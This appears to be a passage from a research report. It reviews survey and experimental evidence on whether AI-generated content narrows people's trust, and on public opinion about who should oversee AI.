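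Some of the correlation may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. A respondent who ticks "somewhat" for every question will seem to trust everybody moderately, and enough respondents like that would produce a positive correlation even if the different kinds of trust were unrelated. The answers do form two clusters, close and distant, so people were making some distinctions. But trust in neighbours and in personal acquaintances belonged partly to both clusters. Trust in neighbours is hard to classify as local or general, since neighbours include both old friends and people whose names one has never learned.

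Close trust and distant trust each had a pooled correlation of 0.30 with trust in public institutions, and close trust had the stronger link in ten of the 22 countries. This surprised Newton and Zmerli, and it fits poorly with the theory that strong local loyalties make people suspicious of the state. But only a third to 40% of people who trusted others also trusted political institutions, so a society where many people trust each other can still have an unpopular government.

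### Trust in governments and agencies

The best recent international figures on institutional trust come from the *Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* by the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries. The survey asked people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. On average across 33 member countries, 40% gave a score of 6 or more, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust, and 43% gave 4 or less. Most interviews took place between September and November 2025.

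Trust in government fell a little after the pandemic and then mostly recovered. In the 18 countries with data for all three survey rounds, the share of people with high or moderately high trust was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. In the 29 countries with data for both 2023 and 2025, it went from 40.0% to 40.7%. On average, trust did not fall between 2023 and 2025, when AI-generated images, voices and text became common.

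The averages conceal large rises in some countries and large falls in others. Trust rose 22 percentage points in Japan between 2021 and 2025, and in Iceland and South Korea it more than recovered from a large drop. It fell between 2023 and 2025 in Chile, France, Greece and Slovakia, and the Netherlands had two successive declines of about the same size. AI tools spread in all of these countries, so national politics and economics are more likely than AI to explain why trust moved in opposite directions.

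Most countries in the survey used online panels in which the pollster fills quotas for traits such as age and sex instead of drawing people at random. People who join these panels might be more or less trusting than those who don't, though this matters less for the trend if the bias stays the same from round to round. The United States is not on the OECD's list of participants, so the figures exclude the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

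People trusted local government more than national government, but the gap has changed little over time, so it doesn't show that trust has retreated to institutions close to home. Distance doesn't explain the rest of the ranking either. People trusted the police, the courts and the armed forces most, and the armed forces are far removed from local government.

One survey question asked how likely the national government was to regulate new technologies appropriately, with AI as the example. Across the OECD, 42% thought it likely, almost the same as the share who trusted the government and almost unchanged since 2023. In the five countries that were applying to join the OECD, the figure was 34%.

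Over a longer period, the trend depends on the institution. Political scientists pooled 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. They estimated that in democracies, trust in parliaments fell by 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019 and trust in governments by 7, while trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5. Trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. Using a different statistical method, they estimated that trust in parliaments fell by 18 points, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

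Even the decline in trust in parliament was far from universal. Trust clearly fell in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Italy, Spain, Brazil and South Korea. It rose in only six, including Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, and had no clear trend in most of the rest. Much of the fall in Western countries came suddenly, around the 2008 financial crisis.

Elected politicians have lost trust, while the officials who apply the law have mostly kept or gained it. That might help a technical agency that inspects AI models, unless people see it as an arm of the government that set it up.

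Some UN researchers are more pessimistic. Justino and Samarin (2025), in *Trust in a changing world*, report a sharp worldwide decline in institutional trust and a mixed record for trust between people. *The Erosion of Trust* (UN DESA, 2025) argues that younger generations trust institutions less than older ones do, and that overall trust will probably continue to decline as they age. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the rise in trust in police and civil servants, unless "institutions" mainly means governments and parliaments. The UN DESA forecast assumes that present differences between generations will persist, which they may not.

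### The American record

The United States has unusually long survey series on trust in government and trust in other people. Trust in the federal government fell steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, fluctuated for decades, and reached record lows after 2016. The series on trust in other people starts earlier, in 1948, but the question changed partway through. According to Kenworthy's notes to his chart, the surveys from 1948 to 1964 asked only whether most people can be trusted, yes or no. From 1972 the question offered an alternative, that "you can't be too careful in life". Many people who would hesitate to call most people untrustworthy will agree that one should be careful, so some of the apparent decline between the 1960s and the 1970s could come from the change in wording.

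Differences between surveys can be just as misleading. In a 2025 international survey by the Pew Research Center, a majority of Americans said most people can be trusted, compared with about a third in the series that Kenworthy uses. Adding Pew's figure to the end of the older series would suggest a large recovery in American trust that probably never happened.

Even the consistent part of the series, from 1972 onwards, can't show whether trust has narrowed, because a fall might mean that Americans had become warier of strangers, or of everyone including their neighbours. It might also mean that they were now picturing different people when they heard the question.

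### The claim that seven in ten people are insular

The most widely publicised evidence that trust is becoming local comes from the public relations firm Edelman, which has published an annual survey of trust for 26 years. *Trust Amid Insularity* (Edelman, 2026) reports that 70% of people in 28 countries have an "insular trust mindset", which it summarises as "I am hesitant or unwilling to trust someone who is different from me." Nearly 34,000 people answered the survey online in October and November 2025.

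For that figure, Edelman asked respondents how they generally felt about trusting someone who "lives by different core values", someone who "believes different facts and trusts different sources", someone who "wants to address societal problems differently", and someone with "a different culture, background, or lifestyle". It then classified 30% of respondents as unwilling to trust such people, 40% as hesitant and 30% as open. The headline figure combines the unwilling and hesitant groups.

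A person can hesitate to trust someone who believes different facts and still have a very wide trust radius. An epidemiologist who is wary of a neighbour's views on vaccines but readily relies on a colleague in Brazil whom she has never met would count as hesitant on that item. The four questions measure caution about disagreement and difference, which may exist within a family or be absent between people on different continents.

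The British results show that high insularity can coexist with high trust in people of other nationalities. According to Edelman's press release, 76% of people in the UK are insular, more than the international average. Yet in the World Values Survey, 84% of people in the UK said they trust people of another nationality, second only to Sweden among 24 countries. The age patterns also diverge. In Edelman's survey, over-55s were the most insular age group, at 80%, compared with 63% of under-35s. But the Policy Institute at King's College London found that older generations in Britain are much more likely than younger ones to trust people they have just met.

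Edelman's data can also show whether insular people have narrow trust or just low trust. Edelman reports the share of all respondents, and of the insular 70%, who trust various groups to do what is right. Subtraction gives the figures for the open 30%, though rounding could shift them by up to three points.

| Group | Everyone | Insular 70% | Open 30% (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 76% | 74% | 81% | 7 |
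| Teachers | 73% | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| My neighbours | 64% | 61% | 71% | 10 |
| CEOs | 54% | 48% | 68% | 20 |
| Journalists | 54% | 48% | 68% | 20 |
| Government leaders | 49% | 43% | 63% | 20 |

Insular respondents trust everyone on the list less than open respondents do, including their neighbours, which is inconsistent with a retreat into their local circle. The gap is largest for people in positions of power and smallest for scientists, whom few respondents can know personally. "Distrustful, especially of elites" would therefore describe these respondents better than "insular".

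Edelman also presents insularity as new. Its chief executive, Richard Edelman, says that people's mentality "has shifted from 'we' to 'me'". But the report gives no earlier results for the insularity questions, so it doesn't show whether the share was lower five years ago. The evidence of a shift comes mostly from people's recollections. Among respondents who said that events of the past five years had affected their trust, 29% said they had gained trust in neighbours, family and friends, and 18% said they had lost it. For national government leaders, 24% said they had gained trust and 40% said they had lost it. People are not very good at remembering what they used to think, and someone angry with the government today may well feel that the anger is recent.

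Where Edelman asked the same question in successive years, the answers show little sign that trust is narrowing. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in neighbours and trust in journalists each rose by three points, and trust in government leaders rose by two. Neighbours and fellow citizens were trusted equally in 2026, at 64%. The repeated result that best fits Edelman's story is a six-point fall in a year, to 39%, in the share of people who get information at least weekly from sources with different political leanings. That could eventually narrow people's trust, but it measures what they read and watch rather than whom they trust.

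The international averages also need care because they give equal weight to countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which top Edelman's overall trust ranking. Newton and Zmerli left undemocratic countries out of their study because people without free speech can hardly give honest answers about the state. An earlier World Values Survey recorded 95% confidence in parliament in China and 98% in Vietnam.

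Edelman's report recommends that businesses and employers become "trust brokers" between hostile groups. Edelman advises businesses on their reputations, so it could benefit from this recommendation. That is a reason to look at the survey questions before repeating the headline, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

### Repeated measures of close and distant trust

In Britain, the gap between people's trust in those close to them and their trust in more distant groups has shrunk since 2005, when surveys there began including questions about trust in specific groups. The gap would have grown if trust were narrowing.

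| Trust among Britons | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People they know personally | Consistently high | 98% |
| People of another nationality | 71% | 84% |
| People they meet for the first time | 46% | 52% |

Trust in personal acquaintances was already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. Trust in both distant groups increased. Trust as measured by the standard question also rose, from 29% in 1999 to 46% in 2022, slightly above the previous peak of 43% in 1981. Each survey included at least 1,000 people, and the 2022 survey about 3,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large.

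Answers to the nationality question may, however, overstate how much the British trust foreigners. 84% say they trust foreigners but only 52% trust people they have just met, even though a foreigner they have just met belongs to both groups. Some respondents may answer the nationality question to show that they aren't prejudiced, without considering whether they would trust a stranger in practice. The six-point rise in trust in people they have just met is the more cautious estimate of how much trust has widened. In 2022 the survey also combined face-to-face and online interviews, and people may answer such questions differently when no interviewer is present.

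Trust in other people rose in Britain between 2005 and 2022 despite a financial crisis, a bitter referendum on leaving the European Union and a pandemic that confined people to their homes. David Halpern, then head of the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies psychology to public policy, suggested that the pandemic might have raised trust because friends and neighbours helped people through it. If he is right, closer local ties strengthened trust in people generally. Among Britons born before 1945, the share who said that most people can be trusted rose from 39% in 2018 to 56% in 2022. Part of that jump may be noise because the subgroup is small, but it suggests that trust can change much faster than culture or national wealth.

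Greece provides one of the first results from the World Values Survey's eighth and latest round. The research organisation diaNEOsis ran the Greek survey in March and April 2025, well after AI chatbots and image generators had spread. In diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026), 14.2% of Greeks said that most people can be trusted, which is very low by European standards but about six points higher than in 2017. The summary doesn't cover trust in the six specific groups, but it does include a measure of tolerance like those Reeskens used. The share of Greeks who said they would not want homosexual neighbours fell from about a third in 2017 to 19% in 2025.

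Changes in Greek trust directly contradict the idea that people are retreating from distant institutions. Trust in the European Union rose by 25 points, in the International Monetary Fund by 14, in NATO by 8 and in the United Nations by 5.5. Trust in the national parliament and government each rose by 15 points, while trust in the army, the universities, the Church, the police and the courts fell. diaNEOsis points out that 2017 was an unusually bad year to start from, because Greece was still in its debt crisis and many Greeks blamed the EU and the IMF for the terms of the bailout.

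The OECD's figures for Greece show either a decline or a recovery in trust, depending on the years compared. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government was above 50% in 2004 and had fallen to 7% by 2012. It then recovered unevenly but did not return to its 2004 level. In the OECD's own survey, trust fell again between 2023 and 2025.

The circle of trust has widened in Britain, and limited evidence suggests that it has widened in Greece too. Results from two European countries can't be generalized to the rest of the world, though. The British data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show whether AI has since made people warier of strangers.

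The international data that could settle the question are not yet available. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* describes a combined file of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, but the interviews took place between 2017 and 2022. The World Values Survey began its eighth round in January 2024 and planned to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, but *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives the end of 2028 as the completion date. Interviews for the next European Values Study started in December 2025 and continue through 2026, according to its *Survey 2026* outline.

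Most of these surveys interview different people each time, so they can show that trust in a country has narrowed but not whose trust narrowed or what else changed in those people's lives. An exception is the Dutch part of the World Values Survey, where Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* project includes a panel of people interviewed in 2012, 2020 and 2026, along with questions about the news media they use. The last two rounds came before and after the arrival of generative AI, so researchers will be able to see whether the same people now trust strangers less and whether trust fell further among those who follow the news in particular ways.

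## Experiments on what AI-generated content does to trust

Surveys can show that trust rose in Britain and fell in Chile, but not whether AI contributed to either change. Experiments are better suited to testing AI's effect. Researchers show AI-generated content, or a warning about it, to a randomly chosen group, show something else to another group, and then compare the two groups' trust. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in other ways, so any difference in trust afterwards very probably comes from what they saw.

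The first two claims in the chain are that AI-generated content spreads doubt and that doubt narrows trust to local groups. Both predict differences of this sort. Experiments have found some support for the first claim, though the most reliable effects are small, and have hardly tested the second.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the SZ invited readers to take a short quiz by emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its website. Of the 17,199 people who took the quiz, 94% were subscribers.

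About half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones came from an AI image generator. The other half took a current-affairs quiz with three pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries shown. The economists wanted the quiz to resemble ordinary news reading, so that the groups would differ only in whether they had to think about AI fakes.

People got 28% of the answers right on average in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the current-affairs quiz. Each question in the AI quiz had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so 28% is barely better than guessing.

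Concern about disinformation was 0.31 standard deviations higher among people who took the AI quiz. Most SZ readers were already very worried, so this was a rise from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust fell very slightly for every outlet and platform the economists asked about: the SZ itself, the public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild, Instagram, TikTok and X. Readers in the control group rated the SZ's trustworthiness at 2.91 out of 3, and the AI quiz lowered that by about 0.02.

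Across all the outlets, trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations according to the July 2026 version of the study and by 0.1 according to the 2025 working paper. These may be the same result calculated in two ways. The average trust score fell by 0.037 points, which is 0.09 of that score's own standard deviation, but standardising the fall for each outlet and then averaging gives about 0.06. The effect is tiny on any of these figures. With a fall of 0.05, a randomly chosen person who had taken the AI quiz would trust the news more than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 49% of the time, compared with 50% if the quiz had no effect.

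The economists also linked about 6,000 of the participants to their browsing and subscription records. In the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version visited the SZ's pages 2.5% more often than the control group. After the first five days, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. But five months later, roughly 4% of the control group had cancelled their subscriptions, against 3% of those who took the AI quiz, so cancellations were about a third lower.

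The cancellation result is harder to explain than the result for visits. It seems odd that a four-minute quiz would keep people subscribed months later when its effect on browsing faded within days. The difference is also only a few dozen subscribers, and the quiz didn't change how much people said they were willing to pay. But the gap in cancellations widened steadily from the second month to the fifth, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely.

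Embarrassment at doing badly doesn't seem to explain the effects either. Within the control group, people who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. Among people who took the AI quiz, the effects on concern and visits were much larger for those who found it hard, which suggests that the difficulty of spotting fakes mattered. But difficulty wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the two groups could be responsible.

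In February 2026 the economists surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-term effects. Neither concern nor trust differed detectably between the treatment and control groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out a lasting rise in concern as large as the original one. The original falls in trust were small, and the survey was precise enough to rule out lasting falls of that size only for the SZ. The respondents were also unusually loyal readers, who gave the SZ an average of 2.997 out of 3.

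The same team ran a larger experiment in September 2025. It involved about 150,000 SZ subscribers, some of whom got an article on how to spot deepfake videos (AI-made footage of things that never happened), according to its registration, Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). The team planned to measure browsing and subscriptions, so even a clear result may not show whether trust changed.

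### Trusting a newspaper less and reading it more

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how people can trust a newspaper less and yet read it more. In the model, readers want accurate information, and every outlet supplies it with some error. The larger the variance of an outlet's errors (how widely they scatter), the less readers want it. Generative AI would add Δ to the variance of every outlet's errors, but an outlet that can check its pictures and sources limits the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

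Suppose a careful newspaper starts with an error variance of 1 and a gossip site with 2, and AI then adds 3 to each. A reader who follows both should weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, the most accurate way to combine two independent sources.

| Invented figures | Newspaper's variance | Gossip site's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 67% |
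| AI, newspaper can't check (α = 1) | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| AI, newspaper checks well (α = 1/3) | 2 | 5 | 71% |

AI makes the newspaper less accurate in both cases, so readers are right to trust it less. If the newspaper can't check anything, its old advantage over the gossip site matters less, and readers move away from it. If it checks well, the gossip site gets worse faster, and readers rely on the newspaper more. With these numbers, the newspaper gains whenever it keeps out more than half of the new error. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes Filipe Campante explaining the general idea to an interviewer: "If something — let's say trustworthiness — becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable."

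The browsing data fit the model reasonably well. The extra visits seem to have gone mainly to political and economic news, where fakes do the most damage, though that estimate is imprecise. Visits to sports pages didn't change.

The model is about newspapers, and nobody has tested it on a regulator, but it could apply to any body that checks things ordinary people can't. As people's general confidence fell, they might value an AI oversight body more if it reliably found dangerous faults in AI models, but not if companies could fool it as easily as anyone else.

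### Doubt about true news

Doubt about news does some good if people mainly doubt the fakes. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 897 Canadian adults, run in November 2023, that tested this. One group watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, such as a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, had really happened.

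People who had seen the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group. Since people called about half the items fake anyway, this is an increase of around four percentage points. The video raised suspicion of genuine news about as much as suspicion of fakes, and people got no better at telling them apart. In their comments, many said that the video had scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore".

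The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. Each person gave eight ratings, but the main analysis treated all of the more than 7,000 ratings as independent, which tends to make chance differences look significant. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person's tendency to answer "fake", the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People who saw the art video also did not differ significantly from those who saw the disinformation video, so it's hard to say whether the warning mattered or any reminder of what AI can do would have had the same effect.

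Training seems to work better than warning people about the danger without telling them how to spot it, as the Canadian video did. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, including written lists of telltale signs, a game, and practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images.

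News stories about AI fakes are more like the Canadian video than the training. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected such stories to draw people to journalism, for much the same reason as in the German model. In June 2023 they gave 658 Dutch adults one of six articles. One was about older workers, and the other five described generative AI in tones from reassuring to alarmist. People who read the alarmist article trusted journalism 0.44 points less on a seven-point scale than those who read about older workers. An article that stressed what society could lose from AI lowered trust by 0.35 points. None of the articles made people significantly less certain which news images were real, or more inclined to read or pay for journalism.

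A fall of 0.44 points is about 0.37 standard deviations, several times the effect at the SZ. But each article had only about 110 readers, and the plausible range for the alarmist article's effect is 0.12 to 0.75 points. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The researchers also found no significant differences among the five AI articles, so they can't be sure that alarm lowered trust.

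The Dutch and German results conflict less than they appear to. In both countries, trust in news fell and people did not say they would pay more for it. The German researchers detected a shift towards the newspaper only because they could see what people did afterwards, which the Dutch study did not record. The participants also differed, since most of the Germans already paid for the newspaper they later turned to.

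American evidence is closer to the German pattern. Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. She concludes that many Americans see established media as a defense against the changes such coverage describes. It isn't clear why Dutch readers reacted differently, but it may matter that the Dutch articles were specifically about AI and that newspapers also use pictures.

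### The liar's dividend

Doubt about true material also helps people who have something to hide. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing deepfakes exist, someone can dismiss an authentic recording as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how this could affect the International Criminal Court. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, he can delay the case and force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts.

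Regulators would face the same problem. If an employee leaked a recording of a manager telling staff to hide a failed safety test, the AI company could say the recording was synthetic.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal misinformation. Participants learned about a politician's scandal, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The researchers thought the lie might help by making people unsure of the facts or by rallying the politician's supporters against a hostile press.

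Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that when people read about the scandal in text, the false denial cut the share who opposed the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around 32% to 34%. When people saw the scandal on video, the denial made no significant difference. This is the opposite of what worries about deepfakes would suggest, because people have always been able to invent text but only recently became able to fake video cheaply. Schiff and colleagues warn that denials of video might start to work as more people learn about deepfakes. In another of their experiments, fact-checking could eliminate the benefit of lying.

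The researchers did not find that false claims of misinformation lowered people's trust in the media. A politician can apparently persuade voters to doubt one story without making them doubt newspapers in general, so the liar's dividend can do harm even where average trust stays the same.

Fact-checking may help less in a country at war than the American result suggests, because a fact-check only helps people who trust whoever carried it out. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's conflict, describes fragile states such as Sudan as places with limited trust in institutions, tight control of information and a great deal of online propaganda. It argues that a deepfake gets people to believe something false, while a false claim that something is a deepfake feeds a general scepticism that leads them to reject something true.

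### Exposure or alarm

Some researchers argue that warnings about AI falsehoods do more damage than the falsehoods. They reason that most people rarely see false news, while warnings about it are hard to avoid. Dobber and colleagues cite estimates that disinformation makes up between 1% and 6% of what the average person in the United States and Europe reads and watches.

The size of the damage depends on how much of the news is false. If someone sees 1,000 news items, 50 of them false, and a warning makes her four percentage points more likely to reject any item, as the Canadian video appeared to do, she will reject two more false items and 38 more true ones. She would have to become much better at spotting fakes, as the trained Americans did, for the warning to do more good than harm.

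Election studies support the view that exposure is limited. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that, across the political spectrum, posts containing deepfakes attracted fewer views than other posts. The accounts that shared the most deepfakes mostly had modest followings. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, report that 80% of the 50 countries holding national elections in 2024 had cases of AI-generated content about the election, but this figure doesn't measure how many voters saw the content.

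AI could still make matters worse if its falsehoods were more convincing than human ones. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested this in May and June 2025 with about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each participant rated eight short news items about the war in Ukraine without knowing whether a human or AI had written them. Humans had produced two of the four true items and two of the four false ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the rest, including the pictures. Participants judged 47% of the AI-generated items mostly or completely real, compared with 44% of the human ones. The gap was small in every country, including those that border Russia or Ukraine.

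*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) likewise found that people trusted fake news written by AI and by humans about equally, except that they trusted AI-written articles opposing vaccines more than human-written ones. If AI-written lies are about as believable as human ones, the damage from AI must come mainly from there being more lies, or from people worrying about them.

People in the European experiment also made more mistakes about true news than about false news. They accepted 34% of the false items as mostly or completely real, but failed to accept 43% of the true ones. Nobody had warned them about AI beforehand. This suggests that people are too reluctant to believe true reports, although Europeans may have learned to be suspicious of news about this war in particular.

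In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) asked 2,735 people to judge the accuracy of news items and varied the share that were false from 17% to 83%. People who saw a higher share of false news came to trust the news less. However, even the lowest share was almost three times the highest estimate of what people normally encounter.

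The estimates of 1% to 6% date from 2022, before most people could generate a realistic photograph in seconds. Tulin and colleagues report conflicting views about what has changed since. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that AI was unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalization of disinformation. By 2025, Wack and colleagues had evidence that AI had increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns. If false content reached the proportions that Altay and colleagues tested, warnings about it would be accurate and useful.

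The German readers' alarm had some basis. They worried more because they had just learned that they could hardly tell a real photograph from a generated one. They may have wrongly concluded from this that they couldn't rely on the news, since very few of the pictures in the Süddeutsche Zeitung are fakes.

Present evidence favors alarm about AI fakes over exposure to them as the main cause of lost trust, at least in rich democracies, but researchers have tested warnings far more often than realistic exposure. Either cause would be enough to support the first claim in the chain, which covers people who merely hear how common AI fakes are. Removing fakes will help if exposure does the harm, but if alarm does it, officials, journalists and AI oversight bodies need to be careful about how they describe the problem. Some oversight bodies publish warnings about AI as part of their work.

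### Trust in government, strangers and neighbours

So far the evidence concerns trust in news. An AI oversight body needs people to trust public institutions, and falsehoods can raise or lower that trust.

*Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed Americans a few weeks before and after the 2018 midterm elections. Of the 3,000 people who answered both surveys, 227 let the researchers record which websites they visited in between. Those who visited at least one known fake news site ended up with about 5% less trust in the media than similar people who had not. But their trust in political institutions was about 4% higher, and their trust in Congress 8% higher.

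Politics explains the puzzle fairly well, because Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and most of the fake news these people read leaned to the right. Moderates and conservatives who visited the sites trusted political institutions more, while strong liberals who visited them trusted those institutions less, perhaps because they disbelieved the stories and disliked the government the stories favoured. By the same logic, AI-made falsehoods that flatter a government could raise trust in it, and that rise would be no more deserved than a fall caused by smears.

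The study was not an experiment, so people who were already gaining confidence in the government may have sought out the sites. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing people with the same level of trust in the first survey, and they found that ordinary right-leaning news mostly did not have the same associations. Still, 227 people is a small sample to split by ideology, and the data predate generative AI. In Thorson's experiments, coverage of misinformation had no measurable effect on trust in politics.

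In registering the German experiment, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), Campante said its aim was to find out how far technology-driven misinformation can alter institutional trust. The experiment measured SZ readers' trust only in media outlets and platforms, not in parliament, the courts or a regulator.

None of the experiments described here measured whether AI-generated content changes trust in strangers, neighbours or family. They therefore provide no direct support for the second claim in the chain, that doubt shortens people's trust radius, and no evidence against it.

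A suitable test wouldn't be difficult to design, but the main obstacle is the number of people it would need. Researchers could repeat the German quiz with a sample of the general public, then ask how much people trust their family, their neighbours, people they have just met and people of other nationalities. They would need to ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, as small as the fall in trust in news at the SZ, they would need about 12,500 people. Showing that trust in strangers fell slightly more than trust in neighbours could take even more. A smaller study would be enough to detect a larger effect on trust in strangers, but it would be strange if a quiz about news pictures changed people's trust in strangers more than their trust in news.

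### Where people turn when they are in doubt

People who doubt what they see online might turn to people they know or to established institutions. A woman who sees a video of a riot in her city could ignore the news and message a cousin who lives on that street, or she could check the video against a newspaper or a police statement. The worry about AI oversight is based on the assumption that people will turn to those they know, which Edelman's figure of 70% "insular" people seems to support. Turning to institutions would do oversight bodies little harm and might even benefit them.

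Most of the evidence suggests that people turn to institutions. After the AI quiz, German readers turned to a national newspaper, and after reading about misinformation, Americans trusted print news more. In spring 2025, the Vodafone Institute, a telecommunications company's think tank, commissioned a survey of 12,086 voters in 12 European countries. Respondents looked to traditional media, AI detectors and state regulation to protect democracy from AI fakes. They thought personal media literacy would be less effective, according to heise online's *Europeans*. Survey answers about regulation are weaker evidence than behaviour, but these suggest that respondents have not given up on public institutions.

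The German result needs a large qualification, because nearly all the participants were subscribers who trusted the SZ almost as much as the scale allowed. Heavy readers visited it more often, while light readers did not change their habits. This suggests that people in doubt lean more on whatever they relied on before. SZ subscribers have a newspaper with a staff of reporters to lean on, but people who have never trusted newspapers or officials may turn to a relative or a stranger with a popular video channel.

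If that is right, AI-generated content would widen the difference between people who already trust institutions and people who don't, rather than shorten everyone's trust radius, and a national average might hardly move. The Dutch experiment, whose participants came from the general public, found lower trust in journalism and no greater wish to use it, roughly as one would expect from a mixture of the two groups. But none of these researchers offered people a choice between an institution and someone they knew, so how many would choose the person they knew is still a guess.

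## Opinion polls on AI oversight and on who should carry it out

Pollsters have asked people whether they want AI regulated and whether they trust the government, AI companies or outside experts to do it. In the United States and the UK, most people want more regulation and most doubt the government. Many hold both views. Pollsters have not asked people to choose between a regulator and a relative.

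### Whether people want AI regulated

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". "Too little" was the majority answer among Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%). Even among the few who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little".

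Researchers at the University of Southern California asked 2,980 Americans a similar question in October 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that 76% said the government was doing too little, as did 73% of people who use AI every day. The overall figure is 11 points higher than in the spring survey, but the two surveys had different samples and questionnaires, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better guide to the trend because Navigator, a polling group that also advises on political messaging, had asked about this before. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

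"Too little" is an imperfect measure of what people want. People may choose it because they want stricter rules, or because they dislike the president and think his government does too little about most things. YouGov (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the government out of the question. It asked 1,099 US citizens between 31 March and 2 April whether AI "should be" more or less regulated. Of these, 48% said much more and 27% somewhat more, while only 4% wanted less. So dislike of whoever is in power doesn't fully explain the demand for rules.

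Support stays high when pollsters describe specific rules. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making companies publish the safety-test results of their most powerful AI systems, and the same share supported independent, third-party review of those systems before deployment. A smaller majority, 80%, would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

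### Whom Americans trust to do it

The most detailed American figures come from Fathom, an organisation that campaigns on AI governance and promotes independent bodies to verify AI systems. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) is based on 2,036 interviews conducted from 28 August to 4 September 2025. Respondents said how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

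| Group | Trust a lot or some |
|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts, including those from public-interest groups | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 54% |
| Non-profit organisations | 51% |
| Technology companies that are developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

In Fathom's detailed results, the 35% is trust in elected officials in Washington, though the summary describes it as trust in "the federal government". Trust in federal agencies was seven points higher. The difference matters because an agency would do most of the regulating. It also fits the international surveys in which civil servants have kept public trust better than politicians have.

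State agencies scored only two points higher than federal ones. If Americans were withdrawing their trust from distant institutions, one might expect a larger gap, although state agencies can also seem distant.

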